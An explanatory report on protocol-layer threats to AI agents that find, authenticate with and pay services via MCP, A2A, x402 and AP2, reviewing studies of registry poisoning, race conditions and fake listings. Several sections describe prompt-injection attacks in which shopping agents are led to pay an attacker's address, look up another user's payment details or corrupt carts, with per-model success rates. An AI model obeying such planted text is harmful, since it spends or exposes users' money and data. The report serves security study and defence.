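# Security threats to tool-using AI agents at the protocol and infrastructure layer

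## How an AI agent finds a service, identifies itself and pays

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice, such as calling a web service or sending a payment. An agent that buys a service depends on systems that others built and run. It finds the service in a registry, which is a directory of services, tools or other agents. It pays through a payment system, gains access with credentials, and may use a session, which is the state a server keeps to link a series of requests to one client. A protocol-layer attack targets these systems. It does not need to mislead the model, so an agent can reason correctly and still call the wrong service, pay the wrong party or act under someone else's authority.

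AI agents connect to other systems mainly through four open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents describe themselves to one another and exchange messages. x402 lets software pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records of what the user authorized. A purchase may involve one of these protocols or all four.

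Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorization determines what that party may do. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed. A nonce is a number meant to be used only once, so that a receiver can recognize a repeated message. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

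The running example below comes from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026). An agent buys a weather reading for 0.01 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of one US dollar. The agent pays on Base, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The exchange takes seconds, and no person approves it.

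### Finding the seller and connecting

An agent starts by looking for a service in a registry. The registry for x402 is the Bazaar, a catalog published by facilitators, the services that check payments for sellers and submit them to the blockchain. A seller adds listing data to its own server's settings, and the facilitator copies the data into the catalog. Each entry gives the service's web address, the price, the token and network, the payee's blockchain address and a description of the inputs and outputs. x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* uses a weather service as an example. An agent can filter entries by price or search in plain language. It can also do this through MCP, and Coinbase's *Discover & pay over MCP* describes a search server that requires no login.

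The agent trusts that a catalog entry accurately describes the service behind it and that the payee address belongs to the business named there. Sellers write their own names, tags and descriptions, and x402's published validation rules for names, tags and icons concern form, such as length and permitted characters. Coinbase's catalog adds some evidence from outside the seller's control. The company's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* mentions "trust signals derived from on-chain activity".

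A listing is also weak evidence that a working business exists. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the Bazaar's 25,163 listings for Base in June 2026 led to only 811 distinct payees. Two bulk publishers accounted for 77% of the listings. The researchers sent one test request to each of the 910 hosts behind the catalog, and 474 replied with a live demand for payment.

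After picking a seller, the agent connects to it over a protocol such as MCP or A2A. Over MCP, the agent fetches a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the model chooses one. Over A2A, the agent reads an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a machine-readable file that gives the other agent's identity, abilities, address and the login method it requires. The two agents then work on a Task, exchange Messages about it, and return the result as an Artifact. Version 1.0 of A2A, which Microsoft (2026) called the first stable and production-ready version, supports signed Agent Cards. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but it doesn't show that the owner runs an honest service or that the tool does what its description says.

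### Credentials and sessions

A plain x402 purchase requires no account or session. Cloudflare's developer documentation lists the client's only requirement as a wallet, which is software that holds the keys to a balance and signs payments from it. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* lists "No sessions or authentication required" as a design goal. The signed payment serves as a limited form of login, since it shows the server that someone who controls the money agreed to pay but reveals little else about them.

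Many services need to know who is calling. A weather provider that also sells subscriptions has to identify the subscriber, and a company that puts the weather tool on its own MCP server will want to restrict who uses it. Such servers commonly use OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues a token that the client sends with its requests. The token is usually a bearer credential, a secret that gives access to anyone who holds it, without proof of identity. This step is therefore safe only if the agent is dealing with the right authorization server and the server receiving the token neither leaks it nor uses it elsewhere.

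The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, tightens the first of these. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients must now validate the issuing server's identity before redeeming an authorization code, and must use each set of client credentials only with the issuer that created it. The second rule is an example of binding, which means tying a signature or credential to one payee, request, client or purpose so that it cannot be used for any other.

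The same July release dropped session identifiers and the opening handshake. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a server could answer a client's first message with a session identifier, which every later request had to include. Each request now carries its own context. The maintainers made this change mainly so that any copy of a server could handle any request. Servers often still need to remember information between requests, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project set out a replacement pattern for this with its release candidate. A tool creates an explicit handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument on the next call.

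The state has therefore moved out of MCP and into the application, where the model can see it. If the weather seller keeps a basket, the agent still assumes that its handle points to its own basket and that the server will reject the handle if anyone else sends it. The server's developer now has to implement that check.

### The 402 reply, the signature and settlement

The agent now asks for the reading. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", a standard web code that had long gone unused until x402 adopted it. The reply states the amount, token, network, payee address and time limit. The agent can compare the price with its budget, but the payee is harder to judge because a blockchain address is a string of characters with no business name attached.

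Next the wallet signs an authorization, which on Base usually follows a standard called ERC-3009. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists its fields as the payer, payee, amount, start and end times, and a nonce. One USDC divides into a million units, so the weather payment is an authorization for 10,000 units. Signing creates a permission but moves no money. Another party can submit that permission to the token's contract, the blockchain program that keeps the balances. The agent relies on the wallet to sign only what the purchase requires, and some other kinds of wallet signature permit considerably more than an ERC-3009 authorization does.

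Wallet providers have begun to add their own limits. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced a product that gives agents a stablecoin balance with spending controls, though InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported that users could so far only claim a name. The controls limit individual payments but leave it to the application to limit a series of payments.

The rest of the purchase, as x402's *Facilitator* lays it out, goes like this:

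1. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
2. The server sends the payment and its own terms to the facilitator, which verifies that the one satisfies the other.
3. If the answer is yes, the server does the work, in this case preparing the weather reading.
4. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network fee (known as gas) and waits for confirmation.
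5. The server returns the reading together with a record of the settlement.

A seller can verify and settle payments itself, but the documentation recommends a facilitator, which holds no customer funds. Wang and colleagues compare verification and settlement to a card payment, where the issuer first authorizes a purchase and the merchant later captures the money. However, a card issuer's hold gives the merchant a guarantee for a limited time, whereas a successful x402 verification guarantees nothing because the payer's balance can change before settlement. A card payment can also be disputed, while a settled x402 payment is in effect irreversible. The seller therefore risks nonpayment until settlement, and the buyer risks nondelivery after it. Some servers release the data as soon as verification succeeds rather than waiting for settlement.

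Both sides place a lot of trust in the facilitator, whose correctness, Li and colleagues point out, "is neither enforced by the protocol nor verifiable by the client". Even a faultless facilitator only checks that the payment matches the terms the merchant supplied. It never receives the user's original instruction, as You, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*. x402 does not establish whether those terms match what the user wanted, which is largely why AP2 exists.

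### AP2: proof of what the user authorized

AP2's central object is the mandate, a signed record of what a user, or an agent acting for the user, has authorized. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may fill several.

| Role | Task | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds the product, assembles the checkout, carries out the purchase | Which mandates the purchase needs |
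| Trusted Surface | Shows the mandate to the user on a screen | The user's informed consent |
| Merchant | Supplies a signed checkout and completes the order | That the Checkout Mandate covers this checkout |
| Credential Provider | Supplies the means of payment, limited to the purchase | That the Payment Mandate is valid |
| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment | That the payment credential belongs to this checkout |

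The Trusted Surface must run without a language model. AP2 expects the Shopping Agent to use one and allows the other three roles to do so. It treats any role that uses a model as a potential attacker, so the role's checks must run in deterministic code even if a model handles its other work.

A Checkout Mandate shows the Merchant that the agent may buy particular items. A Payment Mandate shows the Credential Provider, the processor and any card network involved that the agent may pay for them. Both kinds of mandate come in a closed form, which covers one finished checkout, and an open form, which sets limits that a later checkout must stay within.

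The Merchant signs the checkout, and both closed mandates contain a hash of that signed checkout. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes when the data changes, so verification fails if someone attaches a Payment Mandate to a different checkout.

In AP2's Direct mode, the user is present. The agent assembles the order for one weather reading, and the Merchant signs it. The Trusted Surface displays the order, and once the user approves it, the closed mandates are ready. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, receives a payment credential, and gives that credential and the Checkout Mandate to the Merchant. Each verifying party returns a signed receipt, and the mandates and receipts serve as evidence in a dispute.

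In Autonomous mode, the user approves open mandates before leaving the agent to act alone. For the weather agent, these might name two acceptable sellers and a maximum amount. When the agent finds a reading to buy, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones, so that verifiers can check the purchase against the limits. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which prevents other agents from using them, and the specification recommends the shortest workable expiry time. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the last one, so that one approval cannot cover several checkouts. This rule applies to the Shopping Agent, the only role AP2 assumes may be hostile, so enforcing it depends on verifiers keeping a record of what they have already accepted.

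These names date from version 0.2 (April 2026). Papers about version 0.1 use the names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, as does some later writing, including Valentin's *The Agent Economy*. The old Intent Mandate corresponds roughly to the open forms, and the Cart Mandate to the closed Checkout Mandate.

AP2 and x402 can work together, with AP2 recording the approval and x402 moving the money. A study by You and colleagues found that, in AP2's sample code for this combination, the wallet signs an ERC-3009 authorization whose payee and amount come from the x402 payment terms. AP2's mandates also don't protect anything that happens before they are signed. Catalog entries, tool results and messages from other agents all shape an order, and *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) places them outside AP2's protection.

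### Backers and scale

Coinbase released x402 in May 2025. On 2 April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a foundation to take over the protocol. When the new foundation began operating on 14 July, it had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare (Linux Foundation, 2026). Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. According to AP2's project site, standardization will continue in working groups of FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards.

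Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study in 2026, so they built a testbed instead. MCP, by contrast, is plainly in wide use. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month as of July 2026, although that figure includes downloads by automated builds as well as by people.

The large headline figures for x402 are misleading. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million settlements on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% of the settlements as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, and a further 64% as transfers within a cluster of linked wallets. Facilitators pay the gas, so anyone can manufacture settlements at almost no cost, and reproducing the entire count would take about $356,000 in fees. The amount that reached independent parties is between $188,000,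 the sum traceable to a service in the catalog, and $20.3 million. Ling and colleagues are right not to narrow this range, since the ledger does not record who controls a wallet.

A more recent count appears to contradict this, but it includes payments unrelated to agents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found 18.3 million payments on five blockchains in August 2026. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, included every payment that used the same signing method, and 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains and is unrelated to agents. Ling and colleagues counted only payments relayed by known x402 facilitators. Without that filter, their total would have been $772 million instead of $44 million. After excluding two wallet networks that repeatedly paid the same recipients, Bitquery estimated agent commerce at about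 2.2 million payments a month.

The real market is small and concentrated. The 15 facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested handle 99% of x402 transactions and serve more than 60,000 sellers. A missing check in one facilitator affects every seller that relies on it.

### What an attacker can supply or corrupt

An attacker can interfere with the weather purchase without attacking the model, by targeting the service, the payment details, the credential or the session state. They can list a server of their own, or alter the entry or Agent Card that leads to a genuine one. They can also tamper with the payee, amount, network or time limit that the wallet signs and the facilitator checks. A stolen or overly broad token lets its holder act as the agent or as the user behind it. A guessed, stolen or mixed-up session identifier can attach one client's request to another client's basket and give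 the request that other client's authority.

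## How protocol-layer attacks differ from prompt injection

An attacker who wants the money that the weather agent is about to spend could put an instruction in a catalog description for the model to pay a different address. The attacker could also tamper with the payment terms, so that the agent chooses the right seller but the wallet signs a payment to someone else. One can tell these attacks apart by retrying them with a more careful model. The new model may ignore the misleading description, but the altered payment terms will work as before, because that attack never relied on the model's judgment.

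The description is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the agent itself fetches the planted text, for instance from a web page, an email or a tool's output. Terms in this field overlap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "protocol-level injection" for malicious tool descriptions and replies that reach a model through MCP or A2A, but these are still prompt injection because they work only if the model acts on them.

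### Structural and semantic attacks

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) formalizes this test with two definitions. Let Pr[A(P, L) = 1] be the probability that attack A succeeds on platform P when P runs language model L. The attack is semantic if this probability depends on L. It is structural if, for every L, at least one way of carrying it out succeeds with probability 1.

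The definition requires only one reliable way to carry out an attack because some attacks depend on timing. In a check-then-act race, a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program finishes the action that relies on it. For example, two requests to spend the same token may both pass the check before the server marks the token as spent. Louck rebuilt a token store like the one in AP2's sample code and ran 200 trials in each setup. With one server process, the double payment never went through. With two processes, it went through in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the gap between check and update, and in every trial when the two requests started together.

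A race is therefore a structural attack if the attacker controls the timing. If the attacker relies on luck, the race fits neither definition, since a 30% success rate that is the same for every model is neither certain nor model-dependent. It still belongs with the structural attacks, because independence from the model matters more than certainty when choosing a defense.

Aviv and colleagues made a similar distinction when they scored 48 threats to AP2. They counted unpredictability as an aggravating factor only where a model's decision helps the attack succeed, so it did not apply to stolen signing keys, registry errors or protocol downgrades. They also found that different threats need different tests. Their scanner combines source code analysis, a comparison of what different roles accept, and live probes of an agent. On their testbed, code analysis reliably found three threats that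 the other two methods missed, and live probes reliably found one that the other methods could not detect.

Louck considers three kinds of attacker:

- A rogue service is a seller, marketplace or registry that looks legitimate and controls everything it publishes.
- A network adversary can read traffic or server logs, as an operations team or a monitoring company might.
- A concurrent attacker can send several requests to one service at the same moment.

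The study excludes attackers who can break the underlying cryptography, take over a whole platform or gain physical access.

### The 33 flaws

Louck examined three systems. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents and hires new ones from a marketplace. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a Python framework whose agents find each other through a central registry. The third is the Python sample code for version 0.2.0 of AP2. Louck then grouped the flaws by cause into five structural classes and one semantic class, RC-6.

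| Class | Cause | Attacker | CoralOS | uAgents | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-1 | The platform accepts registry or marketplace content without verifying its integrity | Rogue service | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| RC-2 | The platform takes a payment destination from an untrusted source without binding it to an identity | Rogue service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RC-3 | A credential passes through a channel that others can read | Network adversary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
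| RC-4 | Payment state can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Concurrent attacker | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| RC-5 | The platform has authentication but does not enforce what each caller may do | Rogue service | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| RC-6 | A model follows instructions in a poisoned description | Rogue service | – | – | – |

These figures add up to 32. The thirty-third entry is a chain of three CoralOS flaws, which brings the count to 11 for CoralOS, alongside 8 for uAgents and 14 for AP2. RC-6 has no flaw of its own because Louck classifies the poisoned marketplace entry under RC-1 and treats the model's compliance with it as a second component.

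The claim that the structural attacks work with any model is based on the code, which accepts a registry's reply or passes on a payment address without calling a model. Louck did not test the attacks on a series of models, but the code is good evidence, and arguably better than a trial, since no set of trials could cover every model.

The study's other main claim is that the same failures recur across independently built platforms. This holds for readable credentials (RC-3) and missing limits on callers (RC-5), which turned up in all three systems, but the claim is weaker for the other categories. AP2 has no flaw in RC-1. The only uAgents entry in RC-4 is a missing limit on message size, which has little to do with payment checks. The uAgents entry in RC-2 is a bug that needs no attacker, so it doesn't fit a definition that begins with an attack. The framework gives a new agent one wallet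 key and saves a different one, so after a restart the agent can no longer reach its first wallet.

Many of the other flaws are familiar from ordinary web software. CoralOS, for example, had an open redirect, which lets an attacker use a trusted site's link to send a visitor elsewhere. Such flaws can still do harm when the server also handles payments, but developers already know how to fix most of them.

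### One poisoned entry, eight models

CoralOS downloads agent descriptions from a marketplace without checking for a signature. Louck set up a rogue marketplace server, and CoralOS accepted its poisoned entry every time. This step, which Louck calls delivery, involves no model, so Louck could separate what the platform does from what the model does.

Whether the model then obeys the entry is a separate question. Louck gave eight models a description containing a false instruction to send payments to the attacker's address. He tested three versions of the instruction at three temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's output. Each combination was run 20 times, for 180 trials per model and 1,440 in all, at a total cost of $0.72. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the model selected the attacker's address for the payment, so quoting the address in a refusal did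 not count.

| Model | Developer | Attack-success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0% | 0–2% |

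The attack-success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its stated goal, ranged from 0% to 100%. This spread clearly shows that obedience is semantic in Louck's sense. The individual rates are much weaker evidence about agents in use today, because most of the eight models were already old when Louck published the results in July 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the two Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025.

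Claude 3 Haiku resisted although it is small and cheap, so Louck concludes that resistance comes from alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. The experiment can't establish this, since the models differ in many other ways. The test may also have been too easy, because the false address apparently contained the word "attacker", which a real thief would avoid. Claude 3 Haiku repeated that word when it explained its concern.

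Later results from the same lead author also suggest that resistance is not a fixed property of a model. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a different injection, meant to make a shopping agent look up another user's payment details. Claude 3 Haiku complied in 85% of 20 trials. They also found that an apparent 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in another test was wrong, because the scoring had counted replies as refusals when an output limit cut them off before the model named a product. With complete replies, the rate was 62%. The 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the July study could have a similar cause, because the model gave no reason for declining there either.

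### Valid signatures on manipulated purchases

Prompt injection can defeat a payment protocol even when all its signatures are valid. AP2's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, January 2026) demonstrated the problem with an AP2 shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes, running ten trials in each condition. In one attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description. The agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the attack, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

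In the other attack, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing someone else's stored data. It succeeded in two of ten trials, and in three more the agent made a partial attempt. Neither attack broke a signature. The study is small, with one model, one shopping task and hand-written prompts, so it shows the attacks are possible but gives only a rough idea of how often they would work.

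Louck and colleagues followed with a much larger study in September. They ran Google's AP2 reference code unmodified and assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant, who controls the text and order of its own listings and the contents of the carts it signs. They tested three attacks:

- **Credential lookup.** The text instructs the agent to fetch another user's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 scenarios.
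- **Cart corruption.** The text instructs the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. This worked in 56% of 50 scenarios.
- **Product selection.** The text gives no instruction. It makes a false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product is no longer available, and the agent chooses the more expensive one. This worked in 73.3% of 90 scenarios.

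These rates are higher than a first attempt would typically achieve. Louck and colleagues refined the wording over three rounds, and the credential attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% on the same model. They measured the first two attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample agents, and the third, the selection attack, on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, the selection attack worked only 23.3% of the time.

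The selection attack is the most troubling of the three because it uses a claim rather than a planted instruction that a model could learn to ignore. It succeeded on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41.1%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was only 1.2%. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the attack succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1% of trials.

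In further tests of the attack, Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version of the false claim in all eight trials when a tester pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page listed the same two products without the false claim. Agents normally get a merchant's text by fetching it, so filtering the user's own messages offers little protection.

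### Binding the purchase to the request

Louck and colleagues proposed a defense that mostly ignores the content of the merchant's text and checks the agent's actions. To look up credentials, the agent now presents its session instead of a user's name or email address, and the credential provider identifies the account from the login. The provider then issues a single-use token that only one merchant can redeem, for one particular cart. The researchers verified this design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. They did not report the attack's success rate with the defense in place.

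To protect the cart, the defense records each product and price as the agent displays it. It then rejects any order with an item the agent never displayed, a changed price, a total that doesn't add up, or a payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. These checks caught all seven kinds of cart corruption in the study. Louck and colleagues report no false alarms, which follows largely from the design, since an uncorrupted cart matches the recorded products and prices.

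The checks rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from successful selection attacks, because each cart named a real listing at its displayed price. For these cases, the defense asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that came without a budget, but none of the 8 that came with one. The rule would not stop a merchant who promotes a bad product at the lowest price, or one whose customers approve every prompt without reading it.

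Google's reward program accepted the credential-lookup report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The fix depended on another change, and the flaw was still in the reference code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Where the two kinds of attack meet

The July study opens with an agent that books a business trip. The agent reads a marketplace entry for a payment service, which contains a note with instructions to send the money to the attacker's address. The theft is semantic by Louck's own definition, although Louck calls it one of the 33 structural vulnerabilities. The entry reaches every agent, but the money moves only if the model follows the note, and several of the tested models refused. The example combines a structural flaw, the unsigned entry, with a prompt injection that exploits it.

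Aviv and colleagues had the same difficulty classifying a poisoned tool result on a server shared by a shopping agent and a merchant agent. The result exposes one agent to hostile text and also leaks transaction data from the other. They classified such cases by the first thing to go wrong, which here is that the attacker manipulates the agent's context. This rule works for a catalog of threats, but a developer still has to deal with both failures.

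The boundary also matters less for defense than the July study implies. Louck concludes there that "no protocol patch prevents a semantic attack", but two months later, Louck and colleagues published a protocol-layer defense that blocks two of their three semantic attacks. In the credential lookup, for example, a misled model makes the request, but the provider also fails to check that the account belongs to the person who is logged in. That check would stop the attack with any model. So the replacement test shows whether an attack depends on the model, but not where to fix it.

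Louck says that no improvement to the model can stop a structural attack. This is right where the model never sees the relevant data. For example, when CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it copies the payment address from that server's reply directly into the payment. In an x402 purchase, the agent can see the address and a capable one might try to verify it, but it needs something to compare the address with, such as a list of approved payees or a record from an independent source. Without one, it would have to ask the party it is trying to check. Claude Opus 5 sometimes did this in the selection tests, when it asked the merchant about a doubtful stock claim.

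AP2 can supply such a list. Its sample agent for Autonomous mode names the allowed payees and an amount range, but its sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these limits empty. Louck and colleagues applied the limits to carts and payments that 27 models had produced under attack. The payee list rejected all 634 payments the attacker had redirected, and a maximum set at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated payments. Neither limit would catch an added item that left the total unchanged, which happened in 597 cases. Ordinary code can apply these limits, so once someone has set them, the protection no longer depends on the model's capability.

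### What a 100% success rate measures

Louck reports a 100% attack-success rate for every structural flaw tested on a live system. The percentage adds little to the finding because a server that never checks for a signature will accept an unsigned reply every time. One successful demonstration is enough to establish a deterministic bug, and reporting a success rate suggests that some attempts could have failed.

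The success rate also doesn't reflect how hard it is to get the access an attack requires. An attacker must control the CoralOS marketplace's server or divert traffic meant for it to poison the marketplace. Another CoralOS flaw is useful only to someone who can read the server's logs. The selection attack requires only a product listing. An attack that works 73% of the time for any merchant could easily do more harm than one that always works but that few people can attempt.

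All the structural results also assume that operators keep the default settings. Louck states this and notes that a list of permitted payment destinations would be a further safeguard, which none of the three systems includes by default. Ordinary precautions remove some of the flaws. For instance, less detailed logging stops CoralOS from writing one credential to its logs. Other flaws remain under any settings because the software was not written to verify registry entries. "Structural" therefore describes a platform as configured, and two operators running the same software may face different attacks.

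### Limits of the July study

Louck's study is a preprint by a single author, and its evidence varies in strength. Louck demonstrated about ten of the 32 flaws against running software, most of them in CoralOS. The payment redirection test got the attacker's address into the payment request, but a limit on free test currency prevented an actual transfer. The model study also contains an arithmetic error. Louck gives success rates of 48% to 56% for the three versions of the instruction, but the rates for the eight models average 47%, and with equal numbers of trials the two sets should have the same average.

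The AP2 findings need the most caution. Louck tested one of the 14 live from end to end and based the rest mainly on reading the reference code. Three of the 14 occur only in the Python version, since Google's Go version includes the missing checks. Eight occur in both versions or in code they share. Louck attributes the other three to the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on payees. Blaming the specification for that failure is hard to reconcile with the September results, in which AP2's own software rejected every redirected payment once the payee list was filled in. The main weakness there seems to be a sample agent that leaves the list empty.

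Louck also describes all three as production platforms that already handle real money, which was premature for AP2. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, and Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. A flaw in that sample code matters if developers copy it, but it is not a flaw in a working payment service.

The claim that researchers had previously studied only semantic attacks is also too strong. Louck cites earlier work on x402 payments and replayed AP2 mandates, and had already published, with Dvir and Stulman, a study of three agent communication protocols. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of 284 attacks on AI agents, also suggests that research was broader. It places 70 attacks in a category for tools, MCP and agents' actions, and 57 in one for prompt injection and action hijacking, though the second category has more papers (38, or 39% of the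 total). These categories don't match Louck's, since a poisoned tool description can work by misleading the model. Louck added a comparison of several commerce platforms using one method.

Louck reported the flaws to all three developers on 6 July 2026. Google's reward program declined the AP2 reports, and the other two developers had not responded when the paper appeared on 27 July. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS fixed one of its ten individual flaws, a race condition in its payment budget, and left the code behind the other nine unchanged.

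In November, Google began rolling out an update that lets its Gemini assistant make purchases through AP2 and lets users set a firm spending cap, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). The cap limits how much a manipulated purchase can cost, but it cannot ensure that the agent buys the right product or pays the right seller. Neither the July nor the September study tested this service, so it may or may not have the flaws they found in the sample code.

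## False services in registries and marketplaces

An agent must find the right seller before it can pay that seller. The weather agent starts with a need, and a registry returns a shortlist of addresses for the model to choose from. An agent that already knows a name skips the search and looks up that name in the registry to get the address or software package listed under it.

An agent can safely use a registry entry only if three things are true. First, the entry must come from the party it names, which the agent can confirm with a signature or proof that the publisher controls the company's domain. Second, the entry must match the version that someone approved, which the agent can check only against a stored copy or hash. Third, the address must belong to the named service. Only the service itself can confirm this, because a registry just repeats what the publisher submitted. An encrypted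 connection doesn't establish any of these conditions. It shows that the agent has reached the domain listed in the entry, but not that the listed domain is correct.

### Registry replies without a signature

Two of the three systems in Louck's July study accept a registry's reply without any of these checks. CoralOS's marketplace entries are unsigned, and it doesn't compare an agent's definition with an earlier hash, so whoever controls the marketplace's reply controls the agent's description, readme file and default option values.

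The uAgents flaw is in how the software looks up addresses, so there is no text for a model to judge. To send a message, an agent uses the recipient's permanent identifier to look up its current web address in the Almanac, Fetch.ai's central registry. The software accepts the addresses it receives without checking who owns them. Louck installed the published package, set it to use a false Almanac and looked up a test agent. The software returned the address of Louck's server, then delivered a message there that was meant for the test agent and contained a mock payment credential. The framework ties each agent's identity to a public key, so a recipient could sign its address, but the lookup doesn't use this.

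Because of the same missing check, a false Almanac can also reply with an address inside the sender's own network, and the agent will then send its request to a machine that outsiders cannot reach.

An ordinary seller cannot carry out either attack, because the attacker must control the registry or divert traffic meant for its domain name. Louck mentions diverting traffic by tampering with DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, or BGP, the system networks use to exchange routing information. HTTPS makes diversion harder because the false server also needs a valid certificate for the registry's domain, but it doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the registry itself. In the uAgents test, Louck changed the software's settings to point it at the false registry, so the test shows how the software handles a false reply but not how hard it would be to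 deliver one.

Such attacks are probably rare, but a successful one would reach every client of the registry at once. CoralOS can also load agent definitions from local files, and Louck found a race condition in the code that reloads them.

### Genuine listings and biased choices

A dishonest seller does not need to hijack anything, because anyone can list a service in an open catalog. Li and colleagues measured how often agents would choose such a seller's service. They built a search tool for a public catalog of x402 services. The tool matched queries against names, descriptions and tags, broke ties by trust score, and returned the ten best matches. Three language models then chose services for 15 queries in each of 12 categories, such as weather, document generation and cryptocurrency data.

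In one experiment, the researchers added a single listing to each category and tuned its name, description and text for the model to make it look as relevant as possible. In the other, they added one, three or five fake sellers to each category and gave each seller its own domain and realistic details. The two experiments produced 2,160 decisions. The table gives the share in which the model chose an attacker's listing.

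| Listings added per category | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crafted listing | 71.8% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| One fake seller | 29.3% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Three fake sellers | 52.5% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Five fake sellers | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.2% |

In Li and colleagues' tests of three models, agents chose a single crafted listing 71.8% of the time with the most susceptible model, and chose one of five fake sellers 60.2% of the time on average. Chance could account for much of the second figure. If five fakes fill half of a ten-place shortlist, an agent picking at random will choose one of them half the time. Random picks from a full shortlist would select a single fake 10% of the time, but agents selected it 27.5% of the time on average. Wording seems to matter more than the number of fakes, since one crafted listing did better than five ordinary fakes.

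Competition greatly reduced how often models chose fake services. With five fakes present, every model chose a fake in 93.3% of document-generation decisions, but in only 13% to 20% of decisions in the crowded cryptocurrency category. These figures are rough because each is based on at most 15 decisions per model.

Li and colleagues built their own search tool for the experiment, so the Bazaar's real ranking may be easier or harder to manipulate. They measured which service the model chose, not whether a buyer then lost money. They also did not test manipulating prices, response times, or the apparent link between a seller and a facilitator.

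However, flooding a catalog is cheap, because a fake seller needs a domain and hosting but makes no payment on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues' count showed that bulk publishers already dominate the real catalog. In an April 2026 snapshot, a single domain accounted for 77.5% of the entries, which shows how much of a catalog one publisher can fill, though it is not evidence of an attack. The researchers reported weaknesses in the Bazaar's registration process to Coinbase, and their May paper mentions no fix.

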